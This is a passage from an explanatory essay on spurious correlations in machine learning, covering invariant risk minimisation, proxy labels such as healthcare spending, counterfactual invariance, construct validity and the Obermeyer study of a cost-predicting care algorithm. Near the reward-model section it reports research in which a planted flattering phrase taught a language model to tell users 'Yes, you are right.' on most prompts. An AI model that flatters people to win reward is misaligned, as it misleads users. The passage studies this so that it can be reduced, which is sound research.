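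Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this for the case where the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features. IRM is sure to find the stable features only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses unstable features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the one the developers want, so IRM selects it. Images can have very many unstable features, and most datasets come from a handful of sources.

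For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training data and all the features everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is almost zero. In environments far enough from the training data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the unstable correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. The theorem shows that the objective can't reliably distinguish this predictor from a good one, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

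The hospital example has a simpler version of the same problem. The invariance condition compares what a cue value implies in different environments, so it applies only to values that occur in more than one. If each hospital is one environment and has its own X-ray marker, no marker value occurs in two environments. A model could then use the marker to predict each hospital's pneumonia rate and still fully satisfy IRM's constraint. For the condition to rule out the marker, developers would have to divide the data another way, for example by year, and hope that the hospitals' pneumonia rates changed over time.

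More environments don't help if they are too similar. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity with a number $\gamma$, which is larger when the unstable features differ more between environments. Under fairly restrictive assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

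where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the input, $k$ is the number of stable ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, which leaves the total unchanged. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the total to a quarter. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features.

Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of problems with a single stable direction, which an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples, but only in exponential time. They prove that any fast method would also solve a second problem, finding a few relevant variables among many, which they assume is intractable. This difficulty can arise with only two environments. The result concerns the worst cases and depends on that assumption, so it doesn't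 imply that hospital data are this hard, but it does mean that a failure of IRM isn't always its designers' fault.

### When several predictors are invariant

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 also accepts predictors that aren't invariant. In a simplified version of the digits, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, and colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. A strict version of IRM uses only shape. The solution that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty grows relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, that solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone.

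This happens because the penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions together would help. This predictor is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel. Adding more training environments doesn't solve the problem if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them.

Their other result applies to IRM in its exact form. They describe two cues that can each be −1, 0 or 1, and each value of a cue implies the same thing about the label in every environment. No predictor that uses both cues is invariant, so IRM uses whichever one has the lower training loss. The first cue has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM uses the second cue, which does worse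 than the first wherever $\theta$ is positive.

$\theta$ changes only how often the second cue is 0, a value that gives no information. A blood test could behave like this if a positive result always meant the same thing but more and more results were inconclusive. The test would become less useful for prediction, so requiring a cue to mean the same thing everywhere is different from requiring it to predict equally well everywhere.

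### A stable cue for the wrong thing

Each of these methods needs labels. ICP examines errors in predicting $Y$, and IRM and REx compute their risks from $Y$. When nobody observes the target, $Y$ can only be a proxy label, and a cue can have a stable relation to that label without having one to the target.

A small change to the digit example shows this. Suppose the target is whether the digit really is high, which its shape always shows but nobody checks. In every environment, the person who labels the images goes by colour, marking red digits as high and green ones as low, and makes mistakes on 5% of them. Colour matches the truth at the same rates as it matched the label in the original example.

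| Environment | Colour matches label | Shape matches label | Colour matches truth | Shape matches truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 95% | 77% | 80% | 100% |
| Second training environment | 95% | 86% | 90% | 100% |
| Test environment | 95% | 14% | 10% | 100% |

Only colour now has a stable relation to the label, so both IRM and REx favour it. (ICP would select no cue in either version of the example, because high and low labels are about equally common in every environment and so the empty set of cues passes its test.) Testing the model in a new environment, the usual safeguard, makes things worse, because a model that relies on colour would score 95% there and look robust even though it would be wrong about 90% of the digits.

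Annotators often have consistent habits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom argues that people produce labels by looking at images, so the relation between image and label will be stable if they all label in much the same way. The students welcome this because it explains why ordinary training works so well for recognising objects. However, this stability is good only if the annotators are right, because any bias they share will be just as stable.

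Invariance does carry over from label to target under one condition. Suppose the label catches a fraction $b$ of true cases and wrongly flags a fraction $a$ of the others, and these rates are the same for every value of the cue $C$ and in every environment. Then

$$P_e(Y=1 \mid C) = a + (b-a)\,P_e(T=1 \mid C)$$

As long as $a$ and $b$ differ, the left side is stable exactly when the cue's relation to the target $T$ is stable. The colour-guided labeller breaks this condition because its errors depend on the cue, and spending breaks it because its errors depend on access to care. If spending's errors depend on access at every hospital, any sign of poor access will pass an invariance test as a sign of low need.

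Vlontzos and colleagues propose a test that needs no labels after training. It replaces each patient's value for one cue with values from another environment and measures how much the model's output changes. If the size of the change differs between environments, the test classes the cue as spurious. But for a linear model, the result depends only on how the cue's own distribution shifts, which gives no information about the target. Vlontzos and colleagues assume that true causes have the same distribution everywhere, and they acknowledge that the test can misclassify a real cause when hospitals serve different kinds of patients.

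### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long had to compare groups on qualities that nobody observes, such as intelligence or depression. In 1993 William Meredith gave a general definition of when such comparisons are fair, in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*. A set of cues $X$ is measurement invariant if people with the same value of the hidden quantity $T$ have the same distribution of cues, whichever group $G$ they belong to:

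$$P(X \mid T, G) = P(X \mid T)$$

This condition concerns the distribution of the cues given the target, whereas IRM concerns the distribution of the label given the cues. The two can conflict. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at each of two hospitals. If half the patients are sick at the first hospital and a tenth at the second, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness at the first and a 50% chance at the second. Rejecting the test would be a mistake, since the model only needs to adjust for how common the illness is. Krueger and colleagues likewise observe that when the label causes the input, it makes more sense to assume that the distribution of the input given the label is stable.

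To test measurement invariance, psychologists usually assume that each cue $X_j$ depends on the hidden quantity through a straight line:

$$X_j = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg} T + \varepsilon_j$$

The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the cue rises in group $g$ when $T$ rises by one unit, and the intercept $\nu_{jg}$ is its level when $T$ is zero. Researchers first check that the same cues go with the same hidden quantity in each group, then whether the loadings are equal across groups, then the intercepts, and sometimes the amounts of noise. If the intercepts differ, two people with the same need can get different readings because of their group, and comparing group averages becomes misleading.

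These tests rely on assumptions instead of labels. One is that the hidden quantity accounts for all the correlation between the cues, so that the cues are conditionally independent given $T$. Another is that at least one cue, called an anchor, works the same way in every group. Suppose three cues all have a loading of 1, and their averages are 10, 10 and 10 in a rich district and 10, 10 and 7 in a poor one. If the first two cues are sound anchors, the third understates need in the poor district by 3 points. If the averages in the poor district are instead 7, 7 and 7, the test detects no bias and gives a lower estimate of need there. The data would look the same if need were equal in both districts and all three cues understated it by 3 points in the poor one.

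Two cues taken from medical records may well share a bias. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have low spending and few recorded illnesses, however ill they are. Both cues then understate how ill the person is, and comparing them cannot reveal the error.

### What the view implies for the five cues

If the hospitals audit need in a sample of patients at several sites, they can test each proxy for invariance. The number of chronic illnesses would probably pass if the hospitals record diagnoses in similar ways, and blood pressure would probably pass if they calibrate their devices and the model includes the other causes of need. Past spending would probably fail, since the same need leads to different bills where prices, insurance or access differ. A proponent of the predictive view would keep past spending and adjust its weight at each site.

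A comparison between hospitals might not test either the X-ray marker or the postcode, because a marker may be unique to one hospital and patients from most postcodes go to only one or two. The marker would still fail the requirement, because a new hospital could use the same mark with a very different mix of patients. Postcode would have to predict equally well across years, and it might fail as neighbourhoods change. The view is also limited to the differences that happen to occur between environments, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns what the model's output would be if only one feature of the same case were different.

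If next year's spending is the only label, the ranking could reverse. Last year's spending might be the most stable cue, because the same prices and barriers to care shape both years' bills. Postcode could also pass if poor districts had low bills in every year of the data. The hospitals could then show that their model works equally well at every site, even if it underestimated the need of the same kinds of patients at all of them.

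## The view that a cue must have the right causal link to the target

On a third view, a model may rely on a cue only if the right kind of causal link connects the cue to the target, because a correlation can be stable everywhere and still come about in a way that makes it a bad guide. The strictest proponents accept only causes of the target, while others also accept its effects. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) take a more flexible position, in which an analyst draws the causal diagram for the problem and decides which paths the model may use.

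### Why causes alone are not enough

The case for accepting only causes of the target as cues is that a mechanism often works the same way whatever its inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the working copies of their genes. The basic machinery is probably much the same across species, even though their genomes differ. A model that has learned how a cause produces its effect should therefore keep working when the cause becomes more or less common.

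But a thermometer reading is an effect of the temperature, and a model can reasonably use it to estimate how warm a room is. Handwriting recognition has the same structure, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page. *Causality for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper, reports that when researchers first looked into this, classifiers seemed to infer causes from effects more often than the reverse.

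Applied literally, the strict rule would exclude nearly everything in a hospital record, because editing a patient's list of illnesses or blood pressure reading wouldn't change the patient's need. A defender could reply that an accurate record of a cause should count as the cause. But then it would be odd to accept a reading of something that causes the target and reject a reading of the target itself.

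Part of the rule's appeal may come from confusing prediction with intervention. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, the number of storks may help predict a country's birth rate, but bringing in more storks wouldn't raise it. A hospital would have to find the causes of need in order to reduce it, but can decide whom to call without knowing them.

Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, use causes and effects together. They give the example of predicting a disease from risk factors, such as smoking, and from symptoms. Let $X_C$ be the causes of the target $T$ and $X_E$ its effects. If the causes influence the effects only through the target, then

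$$P(T \mid X_C, X_E) = \frac{P(T \mid X_C)\,P(X_E \mid T)}{\sum_t P(t \mid X_C)\,P(X_E \mid t)}$$

Suppose a patient's illnesses imply a 30% chance of high need. Last year, 80% of high-need patients and 20% of the others had large bills. If this patient also had large bills, the chance of high need rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. Someone who accepted only causes of high need as cues would have to stay at 30%.

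### What would break each link

A cue that causes the target still indicates it when the cue becomes more or less common. If another hospital has twice as many patients with diabetes, diabetes should still create as much need in each of them. This stops being true when the mechanism changes, for example when a new treatment lets people with diabetes manage without help.

An effect is exposed to more kinds of change. A model can adjust if the target becomes rarer, as with the earlier blood test, but it is harder to correct for a change in how the target produces the effect. Suppose prices rise, so that 95% of high-need patients and 50% of the others have large bills. For the patient above, large bills now imply a 45% chance of high need, but a model that still uses the old figures will estimate 63%. People can also change an effect directly, for example by holding a match to a thermometer.

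When a cue and the target share a cause, their correlation depends on the cause's link to each, and a change in either link can break it. For example, postcode predicts healthcare need because income affects both where people live and how healthy they are. It would stop doing so if rich and poor people started living in the same districts, or if income no longer affected health.

A correlation due to selection can disappear without any change in the cue or the target. In the earlier example of a town with one hospital, distance predicted need among admitted patients only because few low-need residents made the long trip. If a new bus route brought in low-need residents from far away at the same rate as those from nearby, distance would no longer predict need.

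Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues built three of these links into text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). One task was to predict whether readers would find a book review helpful. The researchers made a misleading cue an effect of the label, gave the two a common cause, or selected reviews so that the cue and the label matched. They then reversed the pattern in the test data. An ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 12% when the cue was an effect of the label, from 87% to 50% with a common cause, and from 84% to 54% with selection.

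The largest fall came from a cue that was an effect of the label, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Doctors can rely on symptoms because diseases go on producing them in much the same way, but Grunenwald and colleagues could change at will how the label produced the words they inserted. Whether the mechanism linking the cue to the target will last therefore matters more than which one causes the other.

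### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues start from a common way of testing models, which is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. Let $Z$ be the thing that shouldn't matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ when its output would be the same whichever value $Z$ had taken:

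$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for every pair of values } z \text{ and } z'$$

In their first example, a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. The analyst doesn't want the prediction to depend on sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should make no difference. Veitch and colleagues split the text into three parts according to their causal links with sentiment $Z$ and helpfulness $Y$:

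- $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part that sentiment doesn't affect, such as a remark about sizing.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part that has no effect on helpfulness, such as exclamation marks that readers ignore.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part that sentiment affects and that in turn affects helpfulness. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more useful.

An invariant predictor can use only $X_Z^{\perp}$. An ordinary model will probably also use the exclamation marks, because sentiment and helpfulness can share a cause. If book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also click "helpful" more often, then signs of cheerfulness will predict votes.

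In the paper's other example, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the analyst doesn't want the film's genre to affect the prediction. So replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should not change it. The causal direction is reversed in this example, because reviewers write the text to explain a rating they already have in mind. Genre and rating may also correlate through selection. If the data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look like a sign of quality.

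Nobody observes the same review with a different sentiment or genre, so ordinary data can't show directly whether a predictor is invariant. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor must leave a statistical signature that depends on the causal structure. In the table, $\perp$ means "is independent of".

| Causal structure | Signature of an invariant predictor |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features (film ratings) | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
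| The features cause the label, and $Y$ and $Z$ share a cause (helpful votes) | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The features cause the label, and selection links $Y$ and $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The last row also requires the association to be *purely spurious*, meaning that once $Z$ is known, only $X_Z^{\perp}$ helps to predict the label.

Using the wrong signature can reduce accuracy. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of reviews of romantic comedies and horror films, and 70% of the romantic comedy reviews and 30% of the horror reviews come with high ratings. A model that recognises every reviewer's opinion perfectly will predict high ratings for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its predictions depend on genre overall, but not among reviews with the same rating, which is the right signature for this structure. If a developer required $f(X) \perp Z$, the model would have to predict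 high ratings for the same share of each group, and its accuracy could be no higher than 80%.

Veitch and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They trained language models on Amazon reviews with a penalty for departing from one of the two signatures, then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The penalty that matched the causal structure made the models less sensitive to the swaps. When the models predicted the product's category, which is a cause of the text, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

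### What the signature leaves open

A model can have the right signature and still be far from invariant. Suppose a model flags patients with odd record numbers in one district and even record numbers in another. It flags half the patients in each district, so its output is independent of district, yet moving any patient to the other district would reverse the answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no answer would change if the cue changed. Veitch and colleagues also say that the signature is necessary but not sufficient, though enforcing it helped in their experiments.

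Developers could expose the trick with record numbers by editing the input and running the model again. But editing the postcode field changes only one cue, while the definition of $X(z)$ also includes any changes in the patient's illnesses and spending that would have come from living elsewhere.

Invariance can also exclude good evidence. Suppose reviewers use a certain phrase exactly when a film is both good and a comedy. The phrase proves that the film is good, wherever the review comes from. But it would disappear if the film were a horror film instead, so a predictor that is invariant to genre can't use it. If half the films are good, and comedies make up half of the good films and half of the bad ones, predicting "good" when the phrase appears and "bad" otherwise is right 75% of the time. With no other evidence, an invariant predictor has to give every film the same answer and is right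 50% of the time. Veitch and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that the best invariant predictor isn't always the best choice, even for someone who cares only about the worst case.

Requiring a predictor to be invariant to $Z$ can leave it with no usable inputs. Fawkes and Evans show that when all the variables are discrete, an invariant predictor can almost never use anything that $Z$ affects. If income affects people's illnesses, blood pressure, spending and address, a model that is invariant to income must give every patient the same score. The same limit applies to counterfactual fairness, which is the same condition with a protected attribute as $Z$.

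### Correlation without influence, and the reverse

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was not too greasy" to show why an analyst can't find the suspicious cues by looking for correlations. Eisenstein was replying to a proposal to treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

Suppose 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment of any sentence. The correlation depends on who wrote the reviews and could easily reverse among people who prefer sushi.

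The opposite can happen with negation. Suppose these four sentences are equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |

In one dataset, half the sentences with "delicious" are positive and half are negative, and the same is true of "wasn't", so neither word alone correlates with sentiment. Yet adding or removing the negation always reverses the sentiment, and so does replacing the adjective. A developer who selected words by their correlation with sentiment would lose all the information in this dataset and keep "pizza" in the other. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject.

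Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, similarly distinguish irrelevant features from features that matter only in context, using two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Spielberg's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, because a reader needs both it and the surrounding words to judge a sentence.

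They tested the distinction on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They planted two exclamation marks as an irrelevant feature and compared them with word overlap between the sentences, which matters in context. Erasing information about the exclamation marks from a model's internal representation hardly changed its accuracy. They measured the effect of erasing information about overlap only on examples where overlap was misleading, and accuracy on those dropped sharply.

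Features that depend on context are also hard to test. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, the same model was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set also required it to understand constructions such as the passive, so the model's errors there don't show how much it relied on overlap. Veitch and colleagues used a penalty to encourage predictions that were invariant to negation in this task, and it improved accuracy on the hardest group of examples. Discouraging a model from relying too much on "not" can evidently help, even though a model that ignored the word would do the task badly.

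Many medical cues mean different things in different patients. A low blood pressure reading may be harmless in an athlete and alarming in someone with a serious infection. An analyst therefore needs to look at how the model combines blood pressure with other cues, rather than put it on a list of approved or forbidden cues.

### Choosing what should not matter

Counterfactual invariance does not determine what $Z$ should be. The analyst has to choose it in advance, and a harmful cue that nobody thought of will stay in the model. The choice may also depend on the question. For example, the 2025 paper *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to score bullet points higher only when the content is relevant to the question.

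In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply counterfactual invariance to reward models. In their diagram, the true quality of an answer is hidden, and people's stated preferences serve as the label. Features such as length and flattery can affect the preferences directly. To test the method, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected answer the other 20%. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model produced the phrase consistently on 92.67% of test prompts. One of their two penalties reduced this to 62.64%, and the other reduced it to 19.78%.

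The experiment shows that the method can remove a habit that developers have named. But in the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer, so telling the user that they are right is accurate. The researchers decided that the phrase shouldn't count, and they couldn't have learned this from the data. They acknowledge in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a 2026 paper, similarly reports a reward model whose average score hardly varies with the length of an answer to a maths problem. That is an improvement only if longer solutions to those problems aren't better.

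### When the target is missing from the data

Choosing the signature requires knowing whether the target causes the features or the features cause the target. Two of the three signatures also compare cases with the same value of $Y$. If $Y$ is a proxy label, enforcing those two can penalise the better model.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, 40 have high need, but only the 24 of them with easy access to a doctor have large bills. Suppose an analyst decides that access shouldn't affect the model's answer and that need causes the illnesses in the record. The analyst then requires the answer to be independent of access among patients with similar bills. A model that identifies need perfectly fails this requirement because it flags the 16 high-need patients with small bills, all of whom have poor access. A model that predicts bills passes because it flags everyone with large bills and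 nobody with small ones.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method intended for analysts who don't know the causal structure. It considers three possible structures, each with its own independence condition, and favours the one whose condition a model can meet while still predicting the label well. This may help when labels are reliable and the data come from sufficiently varied environments. With spending as the label, however, the method would look for the causal structure of spending and could not detect that need has different causal connections.

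The best reply is that experts often know how a measurement works from evidence outside the dataset. Engineers have tested thermometers in melting ice and boiling water, where they know the temperature, so they can trust a reading in a room where nobody has measured the temperature another way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise suggest inferring the hidden state of a physical system from its inputs and outputs, since the laws of physics don't change between experiments. The expert's causal diagram needn't be complete. Eisenstein notes that someone can know, without a causal model of the whole language, that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are.

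This reply is convincing for physical instruments but less so when the mechanism depends on people's choices. Eisenstein admits that even the direction of causation between a text and its label is often debatable, since a writer may have the label in mind while writing, whereas an annotator infers it from the text. Experts can learn how spending relates to need only from studies that assessed need in some other way, and the relation may have changed since then.

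### Five cues and three rules

If an accurate record of a cause counts as the cause, the three versions of the view give these verdicts:

| Cue | Only causes | Causes and effects | Paths the analyst approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Blood pressure | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Past spending | Reject | Accept | Depends on access to care |
| X-ray marker | Reject | Reject | Reject |
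| Postcode | Reject | Reject | Depends on the role of income |

On this view, a model may rely on chronic illnesses and blood pressure because doctors understand how they lead to need and how hospitals record them. That understanding should include how the records go wrong, such as by omitting undiagnosed illnesses. The model may not rely on the marker, because it reflects where doctors refer patients, and a new referral policy could suddenly break its link to need.

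Past spending is an effect of both need and access to care. An analyst who wanted the model to be invariant to access would have to discard the part of spending that access influences, but no column in the record separates that part from the rest. An analyst would accept postcode if they regarded income as a legitimate influence on the estimate and had no better measure of it. If living in a district also harms people's health, for example through polluted air, then postcode partly records a cause of need, and even the strictest version of the view would have to allow that part.

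## The view that cues must measure the intended quantity and not another

A model that estimates medical need from past spending may end up measuring access to care, even though need does affect spending. Psychologists have dealt with this problem since at least the 1930s, because a test of intelligence or anxiety can easily measure something else, such as reading ability or a wish to make a good impression. They call the degree to which a measure captures the intended quantity its *construct validity*. By this standard, a model may rely on a cue or a proxy label only to the extent that it measures the target and not another quantity.

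### How a measure earns trust without an answer key

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed the case where nothing available is good enough to check a test against. A psychiatrist's opinion may be no better than the test. The paper gives the example of a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter.

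Cronbach and Meehl proposed to check the test against a theory instead. A *construct* is an attribute that nobody observes directly, such as anxiety. The theory links it to other attributes and to things people can observe, and they call this web of links a *nomological network*. We have reason to trust a test when its scores relate to other measures as the network predicts.

Suppose scores on an anxiety test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores have correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but almost no correlation with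 social class or career aims. A test of ambition should have shown such a correlation, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

A measure can replace the standard that people first used to judge it. People first accepted the thermometer because mercury rose in things that felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists later explained why heat makes mercury expand. Today, when a hand and a thermometer disagree, we trust the thermometer. This is encouraging for anyone trying to measure an unobserved target, though nobody has found laws about the need for care that are nearly as regular as those about heat.

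### Two traits and two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this idea into a procedure. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same quantity, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different quantities. Agreement alone isn't enough, because every score partly reflects the method that produced it. They cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, presumably because a rater's general impression of a teacher influenced both.

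Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate the trait from the method. In a hypothetical study, a hospital measures patients' need for care and their access to it, first from its records and then by interviewing them at home. In the records, past spending is the proxy for need, and the number of routine check-ups is the proxy for access.

| | Need (spending) | Access (check-ups) | Need (interview) |
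|---|---|---|---|
| Access (check-ups) | 0.70 | | |
| Need (interview) | 0.35 | 0.10 | |
| Access (interview) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The two measures of need have a correlation of 0.35, so spending has some convergent validity. But that figure should be higher than spending's correlation with a different trait measured by a different method, and it isn't: spending has a correlation of 0.45 with access as patients describe it. It should also be higher than spending's correlation with a different trait measured by the same method, which is 0.70. Spending therefore tracks access better than it tracks need. A hospital that looked only at the 0.35 would have concluded that spending was a weak but usable measure of need. (Campbell and Fiske also check that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, which requires more than two traits.)

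Cronbach and Meehl show how to turn such correlations into rough limits. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If need is independent of access, at least 0.45², or 20%, of the variation in spending is unrelated to need. Judging by the interviews, at least 0.35², or 12%, does reflect need. The share that reflects need could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 80%, a range too wide to be much use without further studies.

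Two traits measured by the same method can correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *EviDial* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it used five methods to judge whether each of nine symptoms of depression was assessable. Judgements about the same symptom had an average correlation of 0.74 across methods, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same method. But *EviDial* warns that these figures don't confirm construct validity on their own.

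### From psychological tests to machine learning

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms from computer systems come from confusing a measurement with the thing it stands for. The paper distinguishes validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to, from reliability, which is whether it gives similar results when nothing has changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably didn't change that much, which suggests the measure was unreliable. But a perfectly steady score could still measure the wrong thing, as spending might.

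Their list of seven aspects of construct validity includes convergent and discriminant validity, as well as content validity, which is whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. They also warn that agreement with poorly validated measures can create a false sense of security. COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts arrests instead of crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same.

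Researchers have since applied these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Most defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

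Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems or little difference between models, they found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The rankings from BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

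Models that are better in general tend to do better on everything, which can make unrelated benchmarks agree, and Desai and colleagues didn't correct for this in their comparisons. Low agreement isn't always a fault. The five signs that make up a newborn's Apgar score, for example, needn't correlate, because each covers a different part of the baby's condition.

Theorists also disagree about what makes a measure valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares Cronbach and Meehl's network account with two later ones. Denny Borsboom requires that the quantity exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the score. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models because it is unclear whether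 a model has an internal "reasoning ability" that could cause anything.

The choice of account also affects whether the hospital can measure need by counting chronic illnesses. On Borsboom's account it can't, because the illnesses cause need and not the reverse. The count can measure need on the network account, because medical theory explains why people with more illnesses need more care.

### The care algorithm that predicted cost

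American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

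The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

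The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score $R$ had the same average outcome $Y$:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score.

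This happened because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

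They then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. "Avoidable cost" in the table means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. All the figures are for the patients with the top 3% of the models' scores, in data that wasn't used to train them.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
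|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive patients and sick patients reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little reason to prefer one label over the others. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

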